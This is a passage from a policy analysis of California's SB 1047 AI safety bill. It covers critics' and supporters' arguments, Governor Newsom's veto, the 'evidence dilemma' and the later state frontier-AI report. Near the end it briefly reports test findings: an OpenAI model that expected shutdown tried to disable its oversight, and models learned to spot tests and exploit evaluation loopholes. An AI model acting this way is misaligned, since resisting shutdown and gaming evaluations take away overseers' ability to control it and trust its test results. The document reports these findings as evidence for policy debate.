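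The example works well for fraud but applies only partly to the bill's critical harms. Danger is easier to recognize when a model writes working code to disable a particular substation. Still, an attack on a grid may well begin with a phishing email, which a developer could not reliably have caught.

The August amendments addressed some of these complaints, including the one about criminal penalties, but legislators kept the requirement to identify customers who use large amounts of computing power and the catch-all clause on other harms of comparable severity.

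EFF asked for a much larger amendment. It wanted the bill to focus on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would give startups, researchers and community groups access to the hardware for large AI projects. EFF presented CalCompute as an answer to "the very present threat" of a market only large companies can afford to enter. This change would have addressed the concentration of power, one of the harms in the DAIR reply, but removed the safety duties altogether.

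Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on 8 August with EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. They supported the goal of responsible AI development and praised CalCompute (Mozilla, 2024). Their concern was open source, which they valued partly for reasons an ethics researcher would share, since outsiders can test an open model for risks and for its effects on civil rights. They asked for a clearer legal standard than "reasonable assurance" and a broader definition of open-source AI, but not for clauses on discrimination or deepfakes. They also compared the developer to a company whose word processor someone uses to type a ransom note.

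Wiener's amendments a week later changed the legal standard and removed the Frontier Model Division, whose powers the three groups had also questioned. In an update on 30 August, Mozilla still warned of serious harm to the open-source ecosystem.

Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, had made a more sympathetic version of this criticism in July. He told Goldman that the aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with positions his company had taken before. But he thought the drafters had misunderstood who trains large models. Public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train them, and their models help scientists and regulators understand the technology.

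The wording of the June draft supports his point. Its definition of a "person" who could be a developer included nongovernmental organizations and any "group of persons acting in concert". Yet it required a chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer to sign the yearly certification, and a loose coalition of academics may not have such an officer. This would probably have had little practical effect at first, because few such coalitions could have afforded to train a covered model.

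Mitchell also worked at Hugging Face, but neither Jernite's remarks nor the joint letter can stand in for her own view of the bill.

### How far the bill met ethics demands

The bill included some of what ethics researchers and digital-rights groups wanted from AI law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the policy principles of TechEquity, which campaigns for technology to benefit everyone equitably, before discussing existential risk. The table compares TechEquity's principles and the demands of the DAIR reply with the bill.

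| Demand | Made by | What SB 1047 offered |
|---|---|---|
| Builders answer for what their products do | DAIR, TechEquity | A duty of reasonable care and possible penalties, for critical harms only |
| Developers carry the burden of proof that their tools do no harm | TechEquity | Assessment before release, for critical harms only |
| Companies disclose training data and model designs | DAIR | No such duty, only a published safety protocol with redactions |
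| People can tell when media are synthetic | DAIR | Nothing |
| Law prevents exploitative labour practices | DAIR | Nothing |
| Affected people help shape the technology | DAIR, TechEquity | CalCompute, which was to be open to community groups |

The Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the committee also quoted, called for companies to test systems before and after release for unequal treatment of different groups. SB 1047 used much the same methods, but only for critical harms.

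The whistleblower protection had the same limit. The bill would not have protected an engineer at a covered company for reporting that its model ranked women below equally qualified men. It covered only reports of an unreasonable risk of critical harm or a breach of the bill's own duties. The engineer would have had to rely on other employment law.

The bill also gave affected people little say. The June draft proposed a five-member board to oversee the new agency, with one seat each for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and two filled by the legislature's leaders. No seat was reserved for workers or for groups that AI systems had harmed. The draft was stronger on market power than its critics usually acknowledged. It required developers selling access to a covered model to publish uniform prices and barred them from anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or access.

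An ethics researcher could fairly have said that Wiener had applied familiar accountability tools to catastrophic harms rather than the present harms that concerned ethics researchers. A supporter could have replied that auditors and protected whistleblowers are useful whichever harms come first, and that a later legislature could have extended the list of harms the bill covered.

### Support from unions and women's groups

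Several organizations that speak for workers, women and minorities backed the bill. The committee's list of supporters in June included the state council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation. In September, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her each wrote to the governor, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). More than 120 people in Hollywood followed with a separate open letter, in which they accepted the warnings of catastrophe at face value. They wrote that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Joseph Gordon-Levitt sign letter* (2024).

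The comedian Adam Conover supported SB 1047 even though he called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing" in a video that The Verge quoted. His criticism is close to the argument about flattery in the DAIR reply. He backed the bill because he thought the billionaires who run the industry were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them.

NOW's president, Christian Nunes, made an argument about present harms in her statement on the veto, *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*. She said unregulated AI would disproportionately harm vulnerable groups, including women, and recalled how people had used social media as "a weapon of hate". Her concern was real, but SB 1047 was a poor remedy because it did not cover harassment or sexual deepfakes. Her support is therefore weak evidence that the bill met ethics concerns, though it does show that someone could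 hold those concerns and see the bill as useful against large technology companies.

Other advocates wanted laws against both present and catastrophic harms, and evidently did not think they had to choose. *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress*, a letter on the website of NAVA, the voice actors' association, thanks the governor for signing a bill against election deepfakes and urges him to sign SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on disclosing training data.

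### Is there a split between ethics and safety?

Researchers worried about ethics and researchers worried about catastrophe disagree about priorities, and Gebru and Torres doubt that anyone should be trying to build general systems at all. But the two groups, which press coverage often presented as rival camps, criticize AI companies in broadly similar terms. The four researchers who answered the pause letter blamed a race driven by "the profit motive" and called for regulation. The AI company employees whose open letter the Assembly committee quoted listed both inequality and extinction as risks. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that corporate governance would not be enough to change this.

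People who agree on that much can support the same duty for different reasons. Some may want outside audits because a company could miss a dangerous capability, and others may want them because companies have a record of hiding bias. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology firms, praised the bill's safety testing and third-party audits and described Americans as "unconsenting guinea pigs". Its complaint about consent would also have fit the argument in the DAIR reply.

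The overlap has limits, because the groups would still have had to bargain over which harms to check for under a shared duty. It continued after the veto, however. In 2025 a coalition that included Tech Oversight California and the Center for Digital Democracy urged Newsom to sign SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, according to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill*. The bill kept protections for whistleblowers but not its requirement for independent audits, which a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed among the provisions removed "to address opposition concerns".

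## The supporters' case for acting before a catastrophe

SB 1047 was an anticipatory rule, a legal duty imposed before the harm it is meant to prevent has occurred, so its supporters had to explain why California shouldn't wait. At a hearing on 18 June 2024, Jacqui Irwin, a member of the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Wiener, "What do you think the harm is in waiting?" According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he replied that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media and were now living with the results. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, said the state should not wait for an "AI Chernobyl". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said nobody had told her they objected to the definition of critical harm.

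The best-known statement of the supporters' case is the letter that Bengio, Lessig and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell sent to state leaders on 7 August. They called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Under the bill, they noted, developers would need no license or government permission, would assess their own risks, and would not be strictly liable (liable for a catastrophe even if they had taken reasonable care). The four admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but they thought the risks probable enough to justify safety testing and said that some could emerge "within years, rather than decades".

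### Harms that cannot be undone

Bengio (2024) replied to Li in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, which Wiener's office helped to place in Fortune and which appeared on 15 August. He argued that the open release of a model cannot be reversed. People were using one open model on a massive scale to generate child pornography, he wrote, and although the developer's terms of service prohibited this, the model was already out and "we can never go back". More capable models were coming, he added, so governments could not wait for their open release before acting.

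His example shows that nobody can recall an open model, but not that a later model could cause mass casualties. The harm he described was a present one, which SB 1047 did not cover. This part of the argument also applies only to open models, because a developer can still withdraw a closed one.

The harm can also be irreversible, whichever kind of model contributed to it. Legislators can amend or repeal a law they passed too early, but if they act too late, they cannot recall a spreading pathogen or bring back the dead.

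Critics could reply that acting early can also do lasting harm. Legislatures rarely repeal laws, and nobody can recover the years of research lost to a bad rule. Anthropic warned that overly prescriptive rules could lock the industry into poor safety practices for the long term. These harms are real, but mostly smaller and easier to correct than mass casualties. If the danger is credible, the irreversibility of a catastrophe is therefore a good reason to prefer a light, adjustable rule to no rule.

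### Why paying afterwards is not enough

The law usually deals with dangerous products after they have hurt someone. Victims sue, and the threat of lawsuits makes manufacturers more careful. Wiener told the committee that people could already sue AI developers, although the courts had not settled how the law applied. He described existing liability as broader than the bill's, since anyone harmed could sue and the damage did not have to reach $500 million.

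Lawsuits work badly for a catastrophe. Money cannot compensate people who have died, and a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an attack does $50 billion in damage and the developer could pay at most $10 billion. Its owners would lose the same amount whether the damage was $10 billion or $50 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to prevent the larger disaster.

The bill's fines were far too small to solve this problem. Any protection SB 1047 offered beyond ordinary lawsuits came from requiring tests and safeguards in advance and letting the Attorney General ask a court to stop a dangerous release.

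### Who can prevent misuse

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued that those who train an AI model have a duty to investigate its potentially catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. It reasoned that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan a mass attack, no court would blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. But AI developers can in principle train a model to refuse to help with destructive acts. This answers Ng's comparison of AI with an electric motor, which cannot refuse to run.

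At the June hearing, a speaker from a San Diego weather-forecasting company objected that developers can't foresee how people will misuse their products. A forecast that helps a conservation group prevent forest fires could also help an arsonist pick the driest day. Li had made the general point in her article, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who has written a book on regulating Silicon Valley, answered her in an open letter. He wrote that the bill asked developers only for reasonable safeguards against a few severe harms, not for predictions of every use.

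The weather company was an unlikely target. Its representative conceded that its model was not covered, and under the final text a forecast that anyone could look up would fall within the exclusion for publicly accessible information. Cases are harder when a harmful request looks innocent, as with EFF's phishing email, because the developer is then only slightly better placed than a laptop maker to prevent the harm.

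### The absence of past disasters

Supporters granted that AI had not yet caused mass casualties but considered this weak evidence about the models the bill was written for. Anthropic wrote in its July letter that present systems were in most cases not yet capable of catastrophic harm, but that the trend in their capabilities made it very likely they soon would be. If no existing model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, years without such an attack are very weak evidence about a model that can.

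*California’s Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (2024), a Foundation for American Innovation piece critical of the bill, summarizes a stronger version of this argument, which is that the time to act on something growing exponentially "is when it feels too early". Pandemics are the standard example. But acting also feels too early when there is no threat. In a pandemic, health officials can count cases and watch them double. For AI, the equivalent would be repeated tests of how much each new model helps with a dangerous task, and little of that evidence was public in mid-2024.

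After the August amendments, Dean Ball granted in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that if dangerous models existed and companies were ignoring safety practices, something like SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to respond. But he didn't believe those conditions existed in 2024, and it wasn't obvious to him that they ever would. Supporters' evidence that they would came largely from the people building the models.

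### Warnings from the developers

AI companies had themselves identified the dangers the bill addressed. In its July letter, Anthropic listed frameworks that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, had adopted for testing new models for catastrophic capabilities. It added that 16 companies had committed at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publishing such frameworks. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us". Lovely found it hard to see how anyone could claim both that AI would matter as much as the industrial revolution and that it could not enable a catastrophe.

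In the CalMatters commentary *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice wrote that the dangers "aren’t science fiction scenarios" and that Google and Meta were lobbying against a bill that would turn their own public commitments into law. He also cited polling in which 82 percent of voters supported the bill's core provisions. Public support is relevant to whether the governor should have signed the bill, but voters have no special knowledge of what future models will do.

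Such warnings may be self-interested. The DAIR reply described them as advertising, and Ng alleged that they were a way of lobbying against open-source rivals. Lovely quoted Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, as saying that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours".

By mid-August none of the major AI companies supported SB 1047. This counts against Ng's suspicion, although a company can benefit from sounding dangerous and still not want to be regulated on that basis. The one prominent exception came later that month, when Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the bill, as Hendrycks reported in TIME.

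The signatories of the August letter argued that if the risks really are science fiction, companies should have no objection to being accountable for them. But a company would have to pay for tests, audits and lawyers even if its models were harmless. The letter is more useful as expert testimony, since all four signatories were professors and three of them were leading AI researchers. Other leading researchers disagreed, including Li and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

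Supporters wanted a law even though companies were already promising to test their models. Wiener said nobody knew who would be running these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would be under. Kagan added that when promises are voluntary, careful companies fall behind those that cut corners. Bengio wrote that society can't let corporations "grade their own homework", though he also said the bill relied on companies' assessments of their own risks. But under the bill, an outside auditor would check compliance and the Attorney General could demand to see the full safety protocol.

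### The comparison with social media

Supporters used social media as their main example of what happens when lawmakers wait. Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* quotes Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, which sponsored the bill, as saying that "we blinked" and were still picking up the pieces. Gandhi listed mental health crises, election interference and the loss of privacy as harms. In an article excerpted on Encode Justice's website, the group's founder, Sneha Revanur, and the actor Jason George wrote that by the time people understood the harms well, the platforms were entrenched and it was "too late".

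A serious weakness of the comparison is that people discovered most of the harms of social media by watching billions of users over many years. George and Revanur themselves wrote that the early optimists had missed the downside. A legislature regulating the platforms twenty years earlier would have had to guess at the harms, and might well have targeted the wrong ones.

Supporters could answer that AI differs from social media because experts and companies had named its dangers in advance. They had done so for weapons and cyberattacks, but that difference makes social media a poor precedent for those dangers. The harms of social media came gradually from ordinary use by huge numbers of people, so they resemble discrimination by hiring software more than a single attack on a power grid. If anything, the comparison supports acting quickly on the present harms that SB 1047 left out.

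The point about entrenchment does carry over. A young industry has fewer lobbyists and fewer customers who depend on it, so regulating it later may be harder even once the evidence is available. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation*, which supported the bill, observed that lawmakers were still trying to catch up on data privacy and that Congress had stalled for years. In reply to the members of Congress who wanted to deal with deepfakes first, it argued that good bills on present misuse don't remove the need to anticipate future harm.

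### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argued in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This general principle underlies much of the supporters' case. Price did not discuss SB 1047 and was criticizing a 2023 *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risks as fearmongering.

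Price started with ordinary institutions that treat some mistakes as worse than others. Emergency rooms test many patients who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In each case, the burden of proof depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Price argued that wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk is by far the worse mistake, so those who want to dismiss it carry the heavier burden of proof.

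His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Officials at NASA, the US space agency, challenged their advice, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggested that the acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the whole species should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he roughly estimated at 1 in 10 million.

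That figure doesn't apply to SB 1047. A $500 million cyberattack would be terrible, but far less so than human extinction, so by Price's own principle it would have to be much more probable to be worth taking seriously. Supporters of the bill need a probability that is substantial by ordinary standards, and the four professors did claim that the risks were "probable".

Price considered the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger talks a victim into handing over his wallet by promising a huge reward. However small the chance that the mugger is telling the truth, he can raise the reward until paying looks worthwhile. Price called the objection reasonable, but answered that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of those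 raising the alarm, and that the probabilities experts had claimed for an AI disaster were "very far from tiny".

This reply is fairly good, but it still depends on whom one trusts, because the claimed probabilities were expert judgments and Price acknowledged that major figures disagreed. His principle is a convincing reason to investigate a risk rather than laugh at it, but it doesn't show that any particular law would reduce the risk or do more good than harm. Critics could also use the principle against the bill. Wiener told the committee about an AI model that had found new antibiotics, and a critic could say that even a small chance of delaying such drugs deserves serious attention.

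The case for acting early depends partly on how much the bill would have demanded. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and took no position on the bill, estimated for the committee that testing a model of that time took weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million, a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. His estimate left out legal costs and any loss from a delayed release. Even so, a precaution at roughly this price can be reasonable without a very high probability of disaster, while a ban on training large models would require one.

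### Enforcement before or after harm

Anthropic accepted most of the reasons for acting early but objected to how the bill did it. In the version it criticized in July, the state could sue for large penalties over an inadequate safety protocol even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement" and proposed to replace most of it with deterrence:

1. Companies spending more than $100 million to train a model would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it.
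2. Before any harm, the state would mainly enforce honesty, by punishing companies that failed to publish or follow their protocol or that lied about it. It could also act against an imminent catastrophic risk.
3. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that had materially contributed to the disaster, even if someone else had misused the model.

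Anthropic defended its approach by arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own policy, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with less experience could easily require the wrong tests. Anthropic also thought this would appeal to honest skeptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril".

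That last point is the weakest in the letter. The danger would fall mostly on other people, and a developer that wrongly dismissed it might not be able to pay for the damage. The law doesn't usually leave such choices to the person taking the risk. It punishes reckless driving, for example, even if the driver hits no one. But a reckless safety protocol was not as easy to recognize as reckless driving, which is why Anthropic's point about immature science is harder to dismiss.

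Wiener had said at the June hearing that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the bill. When Lovely spoke to him later that summer, he welcomed most of the company's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. The amendments he announced on 15 August partly met Anthropic's main requests, as the table shows.

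| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| No penalties over a protocol's content before harm, unless a catastrophe is imminent | Largely adopted for penalties, but the Attorney General could still seek injunctions |
| Courts weigh the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, with some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
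| Remove the perjury provision | Adopted |
| Remove the catch-all clause on other grave harms | Not adopted |
| Drop the duty to identify large computing customers | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days for reporting safety incidents, up from 72 hours | Not adopted |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that the Attorney General could use injunctions too freely and that the new mandatory audits might stray from the core safety questions. It also conceded that transparency alone was not enough, since a company could publish a very weak protocol and face only public disapproval.

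### Marcus's qualified support

The same amendments dismayed some supporters. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus wrote that the state could now use SB 1047 only after something terrible had happened, and that the bill no longer protected anyone against obvious negligence. He warned that companies might take the risk and let their lawyers deal with the consequences years later. He overstated the change, because the state could still act against an imminent threat. But the professors had called the stronger version a bare minimum only eight days before the amendments, so the final bill fell somewhat short of their own standard.

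Marcus supported SB 1047 anyway, mainly as a deterrent. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, had told him that the bill mostly clarified liability that probably existed already, and that the law can't deter people who don't know it applies to them. Marcus also valued the whistleblower protections. He feared that a defeat would convince people that large technology companies always win, and would weaken later attempts to regulate them.

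Marcus agreed with Lofgren that the bill was too narrow, although he found her letter "somewhat problematic". He listed bias, disinformation, defamation and invasion of privacy among the risks it neglected. He warned that legislators might pass SB 1047 and conclude that they had taken care of AI, but he gave no evidence for this. Lofgren treated the missing harms as a reason to put the bill aside, while Marcus wanted to pass it and then legislate on the rest, much as Lessig did with his wildfire comparison.

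In his open letter to Li, Marcus complained that she favored AI governance in general but had no concrete suggestion for preventing mass casualties or large cyberattacks. He preferred SB 1047 because he saw no other serious proposal, but said he would welcome alternatives. Lofgren and Eshoo proposed one alternative, federal controls, but only for weapons.

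## The governor's veto and the evidence dilemma

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his views on the need for regulation were closer to Wiener's than to Lofgren's. He did not accept the critics' claim that the dangers the bill addressed were too hypothetical to regulate. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. He wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols, that bad actors must face severe consequences, and that a law for California alone might be justified, especially if Congress did not act.

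He rejected the bill because he thought it picked out the wrong systems and lacked a basis in evidence.

### The objection to the bill's targets

Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it held large models to strict standards for "even the most basic functions", regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

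In a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said the governor was complaining that the bill "doesn’t go far enough, yet goes too far". Addressing the first complaint would bring more models under the law, while addressing the second would exempt many uses of the large ones. But the complaints are compatible if size is a poor guide to danger, because a law based on size could then miss dangerous small models and still restrict harmless uses of large ones.

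Newsom's preferred criteria suit some harms much better than others. They would cover hiring software, which makes critical decisions with sensitive data. But someone could ask a general-purpose chatbot for help with a pathogen from home, without giving it private data or a decision to make. The same model writes shopping lists for other customers, so its basic functions are no guide to the danger. The setting matters more for the bill's autonomy clause, because a model acting on its own can do more damage in a power company's control room than in a word processor. But most of the bill addressed deliberate misuse, and there Newsom's criteria would have missed the cases Wiener was worried about.

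Newsom also presented regulating by cost and computing power as an alternative to evaluating "the system's actual risks". SB 1047 did both, since developers whose models exceeded the thresholds had to assess what those models could do. His complaint has some basis, because every covered developer had duties even if its model was harmless. But the ban on release depended on a model's risk rather than its cost.

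The governor's warning about smaller models was itself a prediction, and he gave no evidence for it. If he was right, the obvious remedy was to extend the law to dangerous small models, much as Lessig wanted a flood bill in addition to the wildfire bill. A false sense of security would be a reason for a veto only if it stopped legislators from extending the law.

### Asking for evidence while refusing to wait

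Newsom wrote that he would not accept a solution unless it drew on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI and its abilities. He didn't define the phrase, but it most naturally means measuring what successive models can do and projecting what later ones will be able to do. In an invented example, testers give each year's best model the same laboratory-planning tasks, and the success rate rises from 5 to 15 to 40 percent over three years. That trend would give a legislator good reason to expect trouble, even though nobody had been hurt.

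On this reading, Newsom was consistent, because a governor can wait for a measured trend without waiting for a catastrophe. He praised federal work to guard against "demonstrable risks", and researchers can demonstrate a risk in a laboratory before it harms anyone.

His next actions also support this reading. On the day of the veto, he ordered state agencies to expand their assessment of potential catastrophic events and named three academics, including Li, to help develop guardrails, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Their work was to include an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis", as quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In a statement reported by Pluribus News, he accepted a responsibility to protect Californians from "potentially catastrophic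 risks". His demand for evidence did not put off legislation forever, since exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which followed the group's recommendations according to the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025).

The case against the governor is that he never said how much evidence would have been enough. In September 2024, nobody could tell which test result would have changed his mind, so nobody could try to produce it. His own reasoning also gave him some cause to sign the bill, since it would have required developers to run tests and keep detailed records of them, providing data for a trajectory analysis.

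In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the bill would mainly have required companies that spend $100 million on a model to create, publish and follow safety protocols. He found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's statement that companies must adopt such protocols. Newsom had objected to which models the bill covered and named no defect in the protocols themselves, though someone can want protocols and still dislike a bill that requires them.

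Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd", but he gave little support for this beyond the standing of the AI researchers who had helped write the bill. The press release also cited a survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. Like most of what he had sent Lofgren, the survey is expert opinion rather than the measured trend Newsom wanted. Wiener made a better complaint about timing, saying he would have welcomed these criticisms while he could still amend the bill.

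Newsom's two positions are therefore compatible in principle, but he left legislators guessing about how to satisfy both.

### The evidence dilemma

Four months after the veto, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described the same problem in general terms. The report is a review of the science by 96 experts, chaired by Bengio, and grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. According to the report, AI can advance so quickly and unexpectedly that policymakers have to weigh benefits and risks without much scientific evidence. Acting early may produce measures that prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible, for instance if capabilities leap suddenly. The report calls this the "evidence dilemma".

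Some AI harms pose this dilemma only weakly or not at all. The experts considered scams, sexual deepfakes, biased outputs and privacy violations well established. They thought evidence was only gradually emerging for large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of human control over AI. Lofgren, however, had listed workforce displacement among the risks that were already demonstrable.

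The review itself shows how fast evidence can age. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers of the risk assessments to remember that AI had improved since the experts wrote them.

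The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), warns more strongly about acting early, saying that premature action can entrench ineffective interventions and might even do harm. This is worse than the wasted effort described in the 2025 edition, because a legislature can drop an unnecessary rule but may be stuck with an entrenched one. The 2026 edition also says that waiting leaves society vulnerable, but it no longer mentions that mitigation might become impossible. The change in wording may not reflect a change of view.

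The new edition also narrowed its subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, on the grounds that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest. It excluded bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the first edition covered. It judged the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for some future dangers.

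Waiting may not always produce the better evidence that would ease the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer's tests could miss a dangerous capability. A legislature that waited a few years for a clear trend might have many more test results but less reason to trust each one.

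### A wider definition of evidence

The group that Newsom appointed published a draft in March 2025 and a final version in June. In *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), the governor's office described the draft as based on the "empirical, science-based analysis" Newsom had asked for. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047, but the draft's reviewers included Bengio and Lessig, who had supported it.

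The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill and contained no new measurements of where AI was heading. Its account of current capabilities and risks built directly on the international review and added AI companies' own documents, from which the authors concluded that evidence of weapons risks had grown. An interim edition of the international review had appeared in May 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so part of the analysis he found missing was already available.

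The report's main contribution to the dispute was its account of what counts as evidence. In medicine, as the authors noted, evidence-based policy often gives priority to randomized trials. Nobody can run a randomized trial of a biological attack, and the authors considered the science of AI too immature for such a strict standard. They counted systematic analysis of several kinds as evidence, along with observed harm:

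- Comparisons with historical cases can show how companies and governments behaved when an earlier technology was new.
- Modelling and simulation can project the effects of a technology that people do not yet use at scale.
- In adversarial testing, researchers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as in a test where an OpenAI model that expected to be shut down tried to disable its oversight in 5 percent of runs.

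Bommasani and colleagues wrote that people need not see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. This contradicts the coalition that had called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical", and it is a fair answer to anyone who accepts only past casualties as evidence. It is less helpful for deciding how dangerous a particular AI model is. Physicists could predict a nuclear explosion because they understood chain reactions very well, but nobody has a comparably good theory of what the next AI model will be able to do. Bommasani and colleagues themselves described current methods of evaluating AI as "nascent and ad hoc".

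The authors also asked policymakers to focus on marginal risk, as the paper Lofgren cited had. They broadened the kinds of evidence that count but kept that test.

The group did not cover AI's effects on work or data centers' effects on the environment, in line with its understanding of Newsom's request. Lofgren had listed both as neglected harms, and they were the two on her list for which Wiener could name no bill. Newsom himself had counted workforce disruptions among current risks in his veto message.

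### Internet security, tobacco and fossil fuels

Bommasani and colleagues used three main historical cases. One was the internet, which they took as a warning about early design. Its first protocols served a small community of people who trusted one another, and security was weak. In 1976, an article in *ACM Computing Surveys* documented 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000 and warned that most operating systems were too disorganized to secure easily. Twelve years later, a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the internet. It spread beyond his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet became commercial it was too late to rebuild its foundations.

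The authors put the cost of this missed chance at "millions of dollars annually", and in the next sentence they put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP. For the United States that would be hundreds of billions of dollars, so the figures are inconsistent, but the case doesn't depend on them. This case resembles the dispute over SB 1047 more closely than the other two because experts gave warnings well before the worst damage. But people can know that a network is insecure without knowing which rule to write. The authors accepted that the early design also made the internet's enormous benefits possible, and a strict security law in 1976 might have prevented some of them.

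For consumer products, they began with cases where disclosure works well, such as medicines sold without a prescription. With clear standards, manufacturers know what to do and buyers have confidence. Tobacco was their example of failure. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and one by the American Cancer Society in 1954 found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research but emphasized uncertainty in public. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. Federal regulation in 1966 required a single mild line on each pack, and companies fought stronger proposals, such as a South Dakota bill for a skull and crossbones. The full record came out largely through lawsuits. Under a 1998 settlement, the four largest companies had to pay an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

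In the energy case, companies made good predictions and did not share them. In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. They thought a 25 percent increase in carbon dioxide by 2000 was realistic. Scientists at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the climate risks of burning more fossil fuel, six months after an engineer told its own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

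The authors concluded from the history of the tobacco and energy industries that governments should respect companies' expertise but have outsiders check their claims. They said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives as companies in those industries, and noted that many AI companies had published safety frameworks and called for transparency.

### Why missing evidence may not be neutral

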